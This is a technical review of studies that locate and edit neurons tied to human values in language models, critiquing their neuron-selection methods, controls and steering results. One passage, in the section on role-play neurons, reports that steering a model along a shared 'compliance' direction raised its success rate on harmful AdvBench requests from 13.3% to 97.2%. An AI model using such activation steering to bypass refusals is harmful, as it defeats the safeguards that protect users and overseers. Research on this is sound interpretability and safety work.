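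Their step of subtracting the average item also matters for neurons. Every PVQ-RR item begins with something like "It is important to him", and a neuron that responds to this phrase could enter the set for any value if the comparison texts lack the phrase. This would raise the overlap for all 45 pairs of basic values, including opposed ones. A test for the circle should therefore compare each pair's overlap with the average over all pairs.

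The errors that models make when they classify values are more consistent with an explanation based on meaning. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each basic value, and asked for the three values that each text expressed most clearly. In the 20 model runs with reliable output, the first choice was correct 68% of the time. In 50.9% of the 6,153 errors, the model chose a neighbour of the correct value on the circle, compared with an estimated 24.4% by chance after allowing for each model's tendency to overuse certain labels. It chose the opposite value in 6.4% of errors, compared with 10.8% expected by chance.

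Many of the confusions went mainly one way:

| Confusion | First value mistaken for second | Second value mistaken for first |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism and benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity and security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition and conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation and hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

The Jaccard index can't measure this asymmetry, because it gives the same score for universalism and benevolence in either order. A researcher could instead test whether benevolence neurons are active on universalism texts more often than universalism neurons are active on benevolence texts.

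Chetvergov and colleagues examined 62 texts on which at least half of the models made the same mistake. In 23 of them, the models read concern for everyone as care for particular people. In others, they read protection as dominance, or respect for inherited customs as obedience. The researchers conclude that the models err on matters such as who benefits and who has authority, rather than on isolated words.

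This supports the first explanation only moderately. The researchers interpreted the texts themselves and didn't test whether changing words changed the errors. Words could also produce one-way errors if texts about universalism often mention helping while texts about benevolence rarely mention humanity. Some texts may express two values, since the two people who labelled each one chose the same value only 62% of the time.

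The study also shows that the four higher-order groups are a crude guide to how close two values are. Security and power are neighbours on the circle but belong to different groups, and models mistook security for power more than four times as often as expected. NeVA's group measure would count leakage between these two values as leakage across groups, so distance on the circle would be a better measure.

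The neighbour effect can be much weaker in other data. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) trained classifiers to recognise the 19 narrower values in individual sentences. The raw number of confusions between two values was almost unrelated to their distance on the circle, because common values were often confused with others regardless of position. After adjusting for this, the rank correlation between confusion and distance was −0.18, so closer values were only slightly more likely to be confused. The adjustment has the same purpose as dividing neuron overlap by its chance level.

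Han and colleagues found signs of Schwartz's circle of values inside the models, where their value vectors were related to each other as his theory predicts. Vectors from English answers also steered models in other languages, which makes it less likely that the results depend on particular English words. The vectors could still reflect topics, such as careers, that stay the same in translation.

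The labels could also have produced some of the similarity. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers for each value separately, so an answer about winning a promotion could count for both achievement and power. The two vectors would then be similar partly because they came from some of the same answers. If the labelling model also mistakes universalism for benevolence, as many models do, universalism answers will end up in the benevolence group, and the neurons they activate will be counted as benevolence neurons. Researchers should therefore check how many answers two values share before measuring the overlap between their neurons.

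### Matching the words and changing the value

To separate the two explanations, one could write texts in which wording and value vary independently. Suppose that the power texts include the sentence "She wants to run the clinic so that people obey her". The researcher would compare the power neurons with neurons selected from four other sets of texts, of which these are invented examples:

| Value expressed | Similar wording | Different wording |
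|---|---|---|
| Achievement, close to power | She wants to run the clinic so that people admire her skill | He practises the violin until he wins every competition |
| Benevolence, far from power | She wants to run the clinic so that her patients feel cared for | He visits his sick friend every evening |

If overlap depends on the value, power should share more neurons with the two achievement sets than with the two benevolence sets. If it depends on wording, power should share more neurons with the two sets about running things than with the two that are not. Both effects could be present, and this design would measure each.

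Each set would need a few hundred sentences on many subjects, or the result might apply only to clinics and violins. The comparison texts should be neutral sentences on unrelated subjects, because contrasting one clinic sentence with another would cancel out the effect of wording that the test is meant to measure. Each set should also have its own comparison texts. If all five sets used the same ones, a neuron that happened to be quiet on those texts could be selected for every value.

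Researchers could use data they already have to measure, for each of the 45 pairs of basic values, how much vocabulary the texts share and how far apart the values are on the circle. They could then test which better predicts the number of shared neurons. Neighbouring values probably share more vocabulary, so 45 pairs may be too few to separate the two effects.

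## How the selected neurons change with wording, language, amount of data and way of prompting

A researcher could also count the neurons shared by two sets selected for the same value. For example, the two sets could be neurons for the value power, selected from two collections of texts or from one collection in two languages. If the sets share few neurons, the selection depends more on the texts than on the value.

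Most studies of value neurons compare sets by how much each changes the model's answers, not by how many neurons they share. Two sets can have the same effect with no neurons in common. For example, if 200 neurons each add 0.005 to a model's tendency to praise power and are split into two sets of 100, each set adds 0.5. Two sets can also share 95 of their 100 neurons and still differ greatly in effect, if one of the remaining neurons is very influential.

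### Texts, languages and amounts of data

Hu and colleagues compared several ways of finding neurons for their twelve Chinese Social Values. For each method, they switched off the selected neurons and measured how far the model's support for the choice that upheld the value fell. They don't report how many selected neurons the different methods had in common.

The researchers compared neurons found while the model reads with neurons found while it writes. In their usual method, the model reads a story, two choices and a rationale. In the alternative, which follows Deng and colleagues, it reads only the story and the choices, and the researchers record activations while it writes its own response. In Llama-3-8B with Chinese texts, switching off the neurons found during reading reduced support more than switching off those found during writing.

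Hu and colleagues conclude that reading identifies neurons that influence behaviour better than writing does. This is plausible, because the rationale always supports the value, while the model's own response may be noncommittal or support the other choice. But GPT-4o-mini generated both the test stories and the stories the model had read, which may favour neurons that respond to its way of presenting a dilemma. The entropy score also ignores how often a neuron fires. If the neurons found during writing fired less often, switching them off would change the model's behaviour less, however closely they were related to the value.

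Neurons found with Chinese texts also had larger effects than neurons found with English texts. Hu and colleagues suggest that models are more sensitive to Chinese values when tested in Chinese. However, the Chinese sets also had a third more neurons, and the researchers tested each set on stories in its own language. The models' initial support for values differed between languages too. For example, before any neurons were switched off, the models supported patriotism more in Chinese than in English, so their support had further to fall. A fairer comparison would select the same number of neurons in each language and test both sets in both languages.

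In a third experiment, on Mistral-7B with the Chinese data, Hu and colleagues replaced the stories for two values. They used 6,000 questions from BBQ, a benchmark on social bias, for Equality, and 4,000 items from two safety benchmarks, VLSBench and SafetyBench, for Rule of Law. They kept the stories for the other ten values. Switching off the newly selected neurons affected support for Equality and Rule of Law much less than switching off the original ones, which Hu and colleagues take as evidence that their stories are better.

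The result shows that the choice of texts matters a great deal, but it is weaker evidence about quality. If the Equality texts are the only ones in the style of BBQ, a neuron that responds to that style will look specific to Equality. BBQ is also in English, and the paper doesn't mention a translation. If the researchers used it untranslated among Chinese stories, many of the "Equality neurons" could be neurons that respond to English. Safety is also a poor substitute for the rule of law, since plenty of dangerous advice is legal.

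Finally, Hu and colleagues varied the amount of data. They scored each amount with a formula:

performance = 0.5 × n/12 + 0.5 × r/max(R)

Here n is the number of values that pass the lenient test (being among the four that lose the most support). The paper defines r loosely, but it seems to be the total support that the twelve values lose from their own neurons, and max(R) the largest such loss. As the amount of data grew, performance first fell and then rose, with larger swings in Chinese than in English. Hu and colleagues interpret the later rise as a sign that more data helps.

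The formula makes this hard to judge. Randomly chosen neurons would pass for four of the twelve values on average, which gives 0.17 for the first half of the score. Each further value adds 0.04, so a curve can bend because one value moved from fifth place to fourth. The two halves can also move in opposite directions. If max(R) is 80 points, a run in which eight values pass and lose 60 points in total scores 0.71, while a run in which nine pass and lose 50 points scores 0.69, even though the second run's neurons match their values better. A set of neurons that damages the model more raises r whether or not the damage is specific to the value.

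Hu and colleagues don't report repeated samples of the same size, so the initial fall in performance may be due to chance. Drawing ten samples of each size would show how much the score varies and how many neurons the ten resulting sets share. If the overlap rose steadily with sample size while performance went up and down, the problem would probably be the performance score, not the neurons.

### Neurons with and without an instruction

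Han and colleagues come closest to comparing the neurons themselves, because they sort them into prompted-only neurons, intrinsic-only neurons, and neurons shared by prompted and intrinsic expression. Their main analysis uses the top 15% of neurons by score and an angular limit of 30 degrees. As a check, they also tried the top 1% and the top 30% on Qwen2.5-7B, and angular limits of 15 and 45 degrees. The number of shared neurons ranged from 5,663 to 36,929. Shared neurons outnumbered each of the other two groups at every setting, though Han and colleagues chart the sizes of those groups without giving totals.

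These totals are hard to interpret. The model has 28 layers of 18,944 neurons each, so the top 1% is about 5,300 neurons, but the 5,663 neurons reported are supposed to be only part of that 1%. The count presumably pools several values. The ranking of the groups by size is more informative, since random output weights would make all three equally large. But the shared axis is by construction the main direction of the two vectors, and the output weights of trained neurons may tend to align with any direction that is prominent in the model. Pairing the intrinsic vector for power with the prompted vector for benevolence would show how large the "shared" group is when the two vectors belong to different values.

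To find out what each group of neurons does, Han and colleagues multiplied its activations by 7 in Qwen2.5-7B and by 2 in the other two models. They selected the neurons from English answers and tested them in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. The table gives the change in the targeted value's score on the PVQ's six-point scale, averaged over the ten values.

| Model | Test language | Shared | Intrinsic-only | Prompted-only |
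|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | +1.28 | +0.03 | +0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Average of all five | +1.44 | +0.39 | +0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | +1.07 | +0.43 | +0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Average of all five | +0.72 | +0.47 | +0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | English | +0.34 | +0.35 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Average of all five | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.37 |

In the two larger models, scaling the shared neurons has the largest effect and scaling the intrinsic-only neurons the smallest. If the researchers scaled whole groups, part of the difference could be due to group size, since there are more shared neurons. In the smallest model, the three groups hardly differ, and scaling any of them lowers the scores in every language but English. In Korean, the scores drop by around 1.5 points whichever group is scaled, which looks more like general damage than an effect on values.

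Han and colleagues also had a language model describe what activates individual neurons. Shared neurons for security responded to institutional risk and safety. Intrinsic-only neurons for achievement responded to personal projects, effort and setbacks, even where the text didn't name the value. Prompted-only neurons responded more to definitions and obvious keywords. Only 8.7% of the selected neurons had an identifiable value-related meaning when the researchers kept the top 1%, and 5.0% when they kept the top 30%. They regard this share as reassuringly stable, but without the same figure for unselected neurons, we can't tell whether 5% is high.

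The researchers also found that steering with intrinsic vectors gave more varied answers than steering with prompted ones, but this does not clearly hold for neurons. In English, 36.2% of two-word sequences were distinct with the intrinsic vectors and 34.2% with the prompted ones. The gap widened to 40.2% against 20.3% after the researchers removed from each vector the part that lies along the other. With neurons, the figure was lower for the intrinsic-only group (42.6%) than for the prompted-only group (44.0%), and Korean was the only one of the five languages to show a clear advantage for the intrinsic-only group. The intrinsic-only neurons were slightly ahead on entropy, another measure of variety.

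The results also depend on the form of the test. On the PVQ's rating scale, averaged over five languages, removing the common part reduced the effect of the intrinsic vectors in Qwen2.5-7B from 1.74 points to 0.47, but that of the prompted vectors only from 2.21 to 1.62. This suggests that prompting adds a substantial effect of its own. When the model instead answered in free text and GPT-4o scored the answers out of ten, removing the common part roughly halved the effect of both the intrinsic vectors (from 0.98 to 0.48) and the prompted ones (from 1.04 to 0.52). One possible reason for the difference is that picking a category from a list requires following instructions, which what remains of the prompted vectors seems to promote.

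The choice of tokens also changes the result. Han and colleagues normally average activations over the whole answer. When they used only the first five tokens, the intrinsic vectors raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores by 2.10 points, almost as much as the 2.43 points with all tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same change turned a gain of 1.42 points into a loss of 0.12. They conclude that information about the value is distributed over the answer. This may be right, but the five-token vectors may also be longer, because averages over five tokens vary more than averages over hundreds. Since the researchers multiplied all vectors by the same number, longer vectors would change the model's activations more, perhaps too much.

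### Neurons found through role-play

Su and colleagues select all their neurons while the model reads instructions to play a role. If the three groups exist in their models too, the selected sets would contain shared and prompted-only neurons and miss many intrinsic-only ones.

Role-play neurons may be compliance neurons. In Han and colleagues' work, the directions that prompting adds for the ten values have an average cosine of 0.476 with one another. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along their mean raised the success rate of harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, from 13.3% to 97.2%. Steering also helped models follow instructions about grammatical gender in translation, but not instructions to write strict JSON, which the models seemed unable to do.

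However, compliance should mostly cancel out in Su and colleagues' contrast, because both sides share the same instruction. The wording of the role doesn't cancel out. If descriptions of cautious people mention warnings more often than descriptions of reckless people, a neuron that responds to "warning" can be selected as a conservation neuron.

A simple test could check whether role-play neurons matter when nobody assigns a role. A researcher could ask the model ordinary questions without a role and record the activity of the neurons that Su and colleagues select for conservation. For each question, the researcher would compare answers that express conservation with answers that don't. Neurons that are more active in the first group would be candidates for the shared group. The rest may only help the model process a character description.

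### Why unstable answers need not mean unstable neurons

A model's answers to value questions depend on how one asks. Hu and colleagues found that all four of their models gave different levels of support to the same values in English and in Chinese. Han and colleagues average PVQ scores over three prompt templates because a single template is less reliable. Rating written answers adds further noise. When Han and colleagues had three other language models repeat GPT-4o-mini's task of judging which of two answers expressed a value more strongly, the four judges agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

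None of this shows that a search for neurons would be equally unstable. Models usually draw each word at random according to the probabilities they assign. If a model gives two options probabilities of 52% and 48%, five runs of the same prompt will produce conflicting answers about 94% of the time. The activations at the last token of the prompt are the same in all five runs, apart from tiny rounding differences, because the random draw comes afterwards. A search that uses only activations from the prompt would therefore return the same neurons every time.

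The selected neurons are more likely to change when a search records activations while the model answers, because different answers produce different activations. Averaging over thousands of questions removes much of this variation.

Rewording changes the activations before the answer, but it changes a neuron's difference score only if it affects the two sides of the contrast differently. For example, if a more formal instruction raises a neuron's activation frequency from 53% to 60% on conservation prompts and from 49% to 56% on reversed ones, the difference is still 4 points, and the neuron still passes.

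The selected neurons may change even when the model's answers don't. A model trained to be helpful may rate every benevolence item "very much like me" however it is phrased. Two sets of benevolence texts could still select different neurons if one is about nursing and the other about lending money to friends.

### A test on neurons that predict reward

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) gives an example of comparing neurons directly, though it studies a different kind of "value neuron". It uses "value" in the reinforcement learning sense, meaning the reward expected from a state. Its neurons predict, for example, whether the model will solve a maths problem, and are unrelated to values such as benevolence or power. Each is also a single coordinate of a token's vector between layers, not a unit inside the feed-forward layer.

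Xu and colleagues train a small network to predict success from a layer's coordinates, then keep the coordinates that the network weights most heavily. They repeated the search on three datasets, GSM8K, MATH500 and ARC, and found that the selected sets of coordinates overlapped more than chance would predict. They also compared Qwen-2.5-7B with SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero, two models that other researchers had made by training it further. The table gives the Jaccard index for each pair, averaged over three layers.

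| Share of coordinates kept | Expected by chance | Original and SimpleRL-Zoo | Original and PPO-Zero | SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.333 | 0.723 | 0.705 | 0.676 |
| 10% | 0.053 | 0.429 | 0.408 | 0.362 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.283 | 0.290 | 0.236 |

Keeping 1% of the layer's 3,584 coordinates gives sets of about 36. At an index of 0.283, two sets share about 16 coordinates, while two randomly chosen sets of that size would share fewer than one on average.

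Sets can also overlap because a method selects the same conspicuous coordinates regardless of what is being studied. To test this, Xu and colleagues trained the same kind of network on an unrelated task, predicting the next token. The coordinates selected with this network overlapped with the reward neurons by only 0.7%, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. Studies of human values would benefit from a similar control, such as a set of neurons selected with texts for and against football.

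Xu and colleagues did not split one dataset in half, and they say it is still unknown whether networks trained on different samples of the model's answers would select the same neurons. Their settings also list a single random seed. If all the networks started from the same random weights, those weights would favor the same coordinates each time and inflate the overlap. The low overlap for the next-token task is evidence against such inflation, provided that network also started from the same weights. A new test could rule it out by varying the seed.

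They also tested whether the result carries over in practice. A network trained on MATH500 answers from Llama-3.1-8B predicted success on GSM8K with an AUC of 0.692, slightly better than the four alternatives they tried. Question length alone reached 0.661.

### Splitting the texts in half

The same idea works for human values. Psychologists routinely check a questionnaire by splitting its items in half and comparing people's scores on the two halves. With neurons in place of people, a test for conservation in ValueInsight could run as follows:

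1. Divide the 80 descriptions of conservation at random into two groups of 40. Do the same with the 80 reversed descriptions and with the questions, so that the halves have no text in common.
2. Calculate every neuron's difference score in each half and keep the 57 highest-scoring neurons per layer.
3. Count how many neurons the two sets share in each layer.
4. Repeat this with many random splits and average the counts.

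Keeping a fixed number of neurons is better than using the 3-point cut-off, because scores based on half the data are noisier, so more neurons would pass it by chance.

Some neurons pass easily for any value, so beating chance isn't enough. The researcher should also compare one half of the conservation texts with half of the texts for another value. The counts below are invented.

| Sets compared | Neurons shared, out of 57 | Jaccard index |
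|---|---|---|
| Conservation, and paraphrases of the same texts | 40 | 0.54 |
| Conservation, and the other half of its texts | 20 | 0.21 |
| Conservation, and half of the self-enhancement texts | 15 | 0.15 |
| Two random sets | 0.2 | 0.002 |

If these were real results, a paper could truthfully report that the two halves of the conservation texts share about a hundred times as many neurons as chance would predict. But three quarters of that overlap would also appear with a different value, so at most a handful of neurons per layer would be both repeatable and specific to conservation. The gap between 40 and 20 would show that changing the words affects which neurons are selected much less than changing the characters and situations does.

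Using half the texts makes the selection less reliable than it would be with all of them. For scores, there is a standard correction. If r is the correlation between the neurons' scores in the two halves, the expected correlation between two full-sized sets of texts is

r_full = 2r / (1 + r)

By the Spearman–Brown formula, which assumes that the halves are equally good measures, a correlation of 0.5 between halves would correspond to 0.67 for full sets. The formula doesn't apply to the Jaccard index, so it makes sense to report both the correlation and the index.

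The way the texts are split matters more than the number of splits. Each value has only two conflicts, so putting one in each half would be a much harder test than a random split. Hu and colleagues could run this test on their existing data.

The PVQ-40 has too few items to split in half, with only three for power. The PVQ-RR has six, which gives three per half. Suppose each half has 28 items and we look for neurons that respond more strongly to each of the three power items than to any other item. There are 3,276 ways to choose three items from 28, so about 140 of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would pass by chance in each half. If the halves are independent, only about 0.04 would pass by chance in both, so even a short questionnaire can eliminate nearly all of these neurons.

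The next step is to change one thing at a time. Paraphrases change the wording but keep the content, and the PVQ already provides a small change in wording because its items come in masculine and feminine versions. For language, Han and colleagues already use the PVQ in five languages to test neurons selected in English. One could instead select neurons in each language and count how many recur. Having a different model write the texts would reveal neurons that respond to GPT-4o's style. To test the effect of prompting, one would select neurons with and without a role in the prompt, using the same rule and the same number of neurons, and compare the two sets.

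Changing the wording, language, amount of data or way of prompting would not expose a confound present in every version, such as the texts portraying people who reject conservation values as rude. Detecting that confound would require texts in which some people who reject these values are polite and some who hold them are rude.

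## What changing the selected neurons shows about the selection

A neuron can respond to a value without affecting the model's output. Researchers therefore change the selected neurons' activations while the model answers questions and check whether its answers express the value more or less strongly.

Switching neurons off, as Hu and colleagues did, tests whether the model relies on them. If support for patriotism falls, the neurons contributed to it in some way. If it stays the same, they may still contribute, because other neurons can take over. Amplifying neurons tests whether extra activity is enough to change the answers. But strong amplification can push the model into a state it never reaches on its own, so the effect may not reflect what the neurons normally do. Researchers can also suppress neurons that work against the value, for example by capping their activations at zero.

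Su and colleagues write that switching off value neurons would be meaningless. They don't explain why, and half of their editing rule comes close to switching neurons off. The table shows what each edit does to activations of 2 and −0.2.

| Edit | 2 becomes | −0.2 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off (Hu and colleagues) | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply by 7 (Han and colleagues, in Qwen2.5-7B) | 14 | −1.4 |
| Amplify a neuron with a difference score of 0.03 (Su and colleagues) | 2.12 | −0.21 |
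| Suppress an opposing neuron (Su and colleagues) | 0 | −0.2 |
| Edit a value-aligned neuron (NeVA, usual strength) | 3.8 | −0.02 |
| Edit a value-opposed neuron (NeVA, usual strength) | 0.2 | −0.38 |

### Which half of ValueLocate's rule has the effect

To steer a model towards a value, ValueLocate changes a neuron's activation m according to its difference score δ:

- If δ is 0.03 or more, the new activation is m × (1 + γδ).
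- If δ is −0.03 or less, the new activation is m or 0, whichever is smaller.
- Otherwise the activation stays the same.

γ sets the strength of the change, and the main experiments use γ = 2. A neuron that just passes the cut-off therefore has its activation multiplied by 1 + 2 × 0.03 = 1.06, while an opposing neuron has any positive activation set to zero. If both have an activation of 2, the first changes by 0.12 and the second by 2. Assuming similar output weights, it would take about 17 neurons of the first kind to match the effect of one of the second.

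Neurons with higher scores are amplified more. A score of 0.2 gives a multiplier of 1.4, and the highest possible score, 1, gives a multiplier of 3. Su and colleagues don't report how far above the cut-off the scores lie, but unless many are far above it, suppression probably accounts for most of the effect. Amplification must contribute something, because the value scores rise steadily with γ, which appears only in the amplifying half of the rule. Setting γ to 0 and comparing the result with the unedited model would show the effect of suppression by itself.

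This calculation assumes that δ is a share between 0 and 1. If the researchers' code uses percentage points instead, the activation of a neuron at the cut-off is multiplied by 1 + 2 × 3 = 7, and that of a neuron with a score of 20 is multiplied by 41, which would probably ruin the text. Readers can't be sure without the code, but a share fits the paper better, because the paper defines activation frequency as an average of zeros and ones and lists the chosen cut-off as 0.03 in its test of different cut-offs.

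### Results without a starting point

For each higher-order value, Su and colleagues asked the edited model 100 questions from ValueInsight. A language model then judged how strongly each answer expressed the value, on a scale from 1 to 5. The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, so a 60% probability of 5 and a 40% probability of 4 give a score of 4.6. The researchers averaged ten scoring runs for each answer.

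ValueLocate was compared with three methods that other researchers designed to find neurons for factual knowledge, particular queries or particular tasks (LPIP, QRNCA and CGVST). The table gives the scores for Llama-3.1-8B after steering towards each value and away from it. "Rival" means whichever of the three other methods scored best in that column.

| Higher-order value | Towards: ValueLocate | Towards: best rival | Away: ValueLocate | Away: best rival |
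|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 4.68 | 4.42 | 2.21 | 2.35 |
| Self-transcendence | 4.60 | 4.30 | 2.30 | 2.50 |
| Conservation | 4.15 | 3.85 | 1.86 | 2.00 |
| Self-enhancement | 4.08 | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.30 |

ValueLocate leads by 0.20 to 0.30 points when steering towards a value. The paper describes the ± figures beside its scores as variances, and a typical one is 0.06. That would mean a standard deviation of 0.24, about as large as the lead, but if the figures are actually standard deviations, the lead is several times larger than they are. Either way, they seem to reflect how much the ten scoring runs differ, not how much the scores would change with another 100 questions.

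When steering towards a value, ValueLocate scores highest in 14 of 16 comparisons across the four models. It ties with CGVST on conservation in Llama-3.2-1B and scores slightly lower than CGVST on self-enhancement in Gemma-2-9B.

None of the tables gives a score for the unedited model, so we can't tell how much the edits changed the scores. For openness to change, an unedited score of 3.4 would mean that steering has a large effect in both directions, while 4.5 would mean that steering towards the value hardly raises the score. A high unedited score is quite possible, because GPT-4o wrote the questions to bring out the value, and the judge rates how relevant the answer is to that value.

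The gap between the score when steering towards a value and the score when steering away from it doesn't depend on the starting score. For ValueLocate, this gap ranges from 2.29 to 2.88 points. For each value, the competing method that scores best when steering towards it produces a gap 78% to 90% as large. So methods that weren't designed for values find neurons that shift the scores almost as far. Either the methods select many of the same neurons, or many different sets of neurons have this effect.

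Su and colleagues don't report how many neurons each method selected or how much the sets overlap. They also don't explain how they edited the neurons selected by the rival methods. Their editing rule requires a difference score, which those methods don't calculate.

On the PVQ-40, ValueLocate's scores in Llama-3.1-8B are 4.55, 4.48, 4.02 and 3.95, in the same order as in the table. A judge again gave these scores on a scale from 1 to 5, so they aren't comparable with human scores on the questionnaire's six-point scale.

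These PVQ-40 scores are also 0.12 or 0.13 points below the ValueInsight scores for all four values. In all 64 combinations of model, method and value in the table, steering towards the value gives a PVQ-40 score between 0.12 and 0.15 points below the ValueInsight score, and a score on ValueBench, a collection of 44 psychological questionnaires, between 0.05 and 0.08 points below the ValueInsight score.

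The gaps are much more regular than one would expect. New questions usually suit some models and values better than others, and noise of only 0.03 points in each score would make the gaps vary more than this. Su and colleagues don't comment on the pattern. Until someone explains it or repeats the test, the PVQ-40 results add little to those on ValueInsight.

### Random neurons

Su and colleagues also edited 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 of the selected neurons for each value, then edited the same number of random neurons. The value scores rose with the number of selected neurons edited, while editing random neurons made no substantial difference.

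Ten neurons are about one in 46,000 of those in Llama-3.1-8B, so a visible effect from multiplying them by 1.06 would be surprising. The ten may have had much higher difference scores, or some may have been opposing neurons that the rule suppressed. The researchers don't report how they picked the ten.

The comparison may also be weaker than it looks. Most random neurons have difference scores close to zero, and the rule leaves a neuron unchanged if its score is between −0.03 and 0.03. If the researchers applied the rule as written, they hardly edited the random neurons, so the model's scores had to stay about the same. A fair comparison would give the random neurons the same multipliers and caps as the selected ones. The paper says the manipulations were the same, which suggests something like this, but it gives no details.

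*Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* has a similar control for NeVA. Its rule changes the activation m of each selected neuron to

m × (1 + sign(m) × sign(s) × β)

where s is the cosine between the neuron's output weights and the probe's direction, and β is the strength, usually 0.9. Since m × sign(m) is simply |m|, the size of the activation, the new activation equals

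m + β × |m| × sign(s)

The edit therefore raises the activation of every aligned neuron and lowers that of every opposed one. Both changes push the token's vector towards the probe's direction.

The NeVA study varied the strength for achievement in Llama-3-8B, always editing 3% of each layer.

| Strength β | Control success | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 6% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 26% | Not given |
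| 0.6 | 36% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 47% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 49% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 52% | 98% |
| 1.0 | 61% | 98% |

Control success rises at every step, with little loss of fluency. Editing lowers Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge and reasoning, only from 65.7% to an average of 64.1% across edits for the ten values. General damage to the model is therefore unlikely to explain the change in its answers.

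When the researchers applied the same rule to an equal number of random neurons, the results were close to those of the unedited model. But NeVA's neurons should have a larger effect than random ones even if none of them is special. The rule also makes random neurons push towards the probe's direction, but less strongly, because their output weights are less aligned with it. If a layer's output weights were pure noise, the 3% with the largest cosines with that direction would still be about three times as well aligned, on average, as a random 3%.

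A commenter on *do we need sparsity afterall*, a LessWrong post about another way of ranking neurons, made a similar objection, that ranking would find a small set with a large effect even among random neurons. The post's author replied that the ranking also uses the difference in activation between two nearly identical prompts, which seems to filter out neurons that have a large effect in any context.

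The strength sweep allows a rough check. If random neurons push a third as hard, editing them at a strength of 0.9 should be like editing the selected ones at about 0.3. Linear interpolation between control success of 6% at zero strength and 26% at 0.5 gives about 18% at 0.3. If the random neurons reached 18%, NeVA's advantage could be due entirely to a harder push, but if they stayed near 6%, the selected neurons would probably have some further advantage. The text gives no figure for the random neurons but describes them as close to the unedited model, which suggests that the selected neurons do have a further advantage.

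### Stronger controls

If changing the selected neurons has a larger effect than changing random ones, the selection contains some information about what the neurons do. This doesn't show that the neurons are specific to one value, or that they are related to values at all.

A better comparison would use neurons from the same layers with similar activation frequencies, activation strengths and lengths of output weights. A simple random sample may include many neurons that hardly ever fire, and multiplying an activation of zero has no effect, whereas Su and colleagues' rule selects only neurons that are active on at least 3% of the prompts on one side of the contrast.

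Testing whether neurons are specific to one value requires a different control, in which the researcher edits the neurons selected for that value and measures the effects on other values. Su and colleagues report only the score for the value they steer towards or away from. The NeVA study measures effects on other values as "value leakage".

In one of the paper's examples, the model is asked whether David should help a friend move house and miss a weekend away with his partner. The model edited for benevolence begins "Of course!", while the other methods produce lists of things to consider. The same question needs to be tested with the power neurons edited, because if that also produced "Of course!", the edits would be making the model more decisive rather than more benevolent.

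A third control would use neurons selected with shuffled labels. These neurons would share whatever makes a neuron easy to select, such as an activation sum close to zero, but would have no systematic link to the value. Any one shuffled set could raise or lower the value score by luck, so the researcher would edit several sets. By chance alone, the real selection would have a larger effect than all of 19 shuffled selections 1 time in 20.

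Even if the selected neurons passed all three tests, other neurons might work too. A researcher could check this by excluding the selected neurons and editing the next best set instead. NeVA's results for achievement suggest that this set would also work, since editing 2% of each layer instead of 1% raised control success from 33% to 47%.

The selected set may also contain unnecessary neurons. Zheng and colleagues ask whether all the neurons that most existing methods change are directly related to personality. They note that these methods have to change many neurons, which makes the model perform significantly worse. Leaving out one group of neurons at a time would show which groups the effect depends on.

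### Testing on familiar questions

Su and colleagues take their main test questions from the dataset they used to select the neurons, and may have used the same questions for both. The contrast cancels out a neuron's response to the question itself, so any overlap is less serious than it sounds.

The test prompt doesn't seem to contain any of the descriptions, and reusing them would be worse. It asks the model to imagine that it is a real person and to answer with its authentic thoughts and emotions. If so, the study has the strength of showing that neurons found during role-play also affect answers when the prompt doesn't assign the model a value. The main remaining problem is that GPT-4o wrote all the questions from one list of terms, so the effect may be smaller on other kinds of question.

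Han and colleagues select their neurons on real conversations and test them on the PVQ, which avoids this problem. But they also used the PVQ to choose which layer to intervene in. They then used the highest multiplier that lowered the model's MMLU score by less than 5 points. Because they tuned the edits on the PVQ, the gains on it are probably somewhat higher than they would be on a new questionnaire.

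Their second, cleaner test used dilemmas in which values conflict. GPT-4o wrote 3,000 of them, and the researchers checked them by hand and discarded 27. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the edited model's answer expressed the target value more strongly than the original answer. Neurons shared by prompted and intrinsic expression again had the largest effect, so the ranking of the groups doesn't depend on the PVQ's rating scale. Improvements are hard to detect with this measure for values such as benevolence, because the model's original answers already express them strongly.

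### From questionnaire answers to choices

After an edit, a model may rate itself as caring more about power but still make the same choices. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared ten models' answers to the PVQ-40 with their choices in 3,000 situations taken from Reddit posts asking for advice. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote one action per basic value for every situation, and the researchers arranged these actions into 15,000 four-option questions, with each option expressing a different value.

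Huang and colleagues then correlated the PVQ scores for the ten values with how often the models chose each value's action. The correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 participants in the United States. They call this a gap between knowledge and action.

The evidence for such a gap is fairly weak. Each correlation is based on only ten values, and ten unrelated pairs of numbers would give a correlation of 0.32 or stronger, positive or negative, more than a third of the time. Using ten models adds little evidence because their choices were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 or more between models.

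The choices may also depend on which action is the best advice. In one question, a separated father plans to take his young son to his new partner's house without discussing it with the mother. The mother's options include proposing a meeting about their agreement and using her position as a parent to insist on being consulted. Most people would probably suggest the meeting, however much they value power. This could also explain why the average choices of models and people correlate at 0.99.

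For neuron editing, the larger limitation is that the study compares the levels of PVQ ratings and action choices, not how they change. A model could rate power low on the PVQ and still choose power actions fairly often, and an edit could raise both the rating and the frequency of those choices. An edit could also make the model more likely to write "very much like me" without affecting its choices. A low correlation between levels is compatible with either result.

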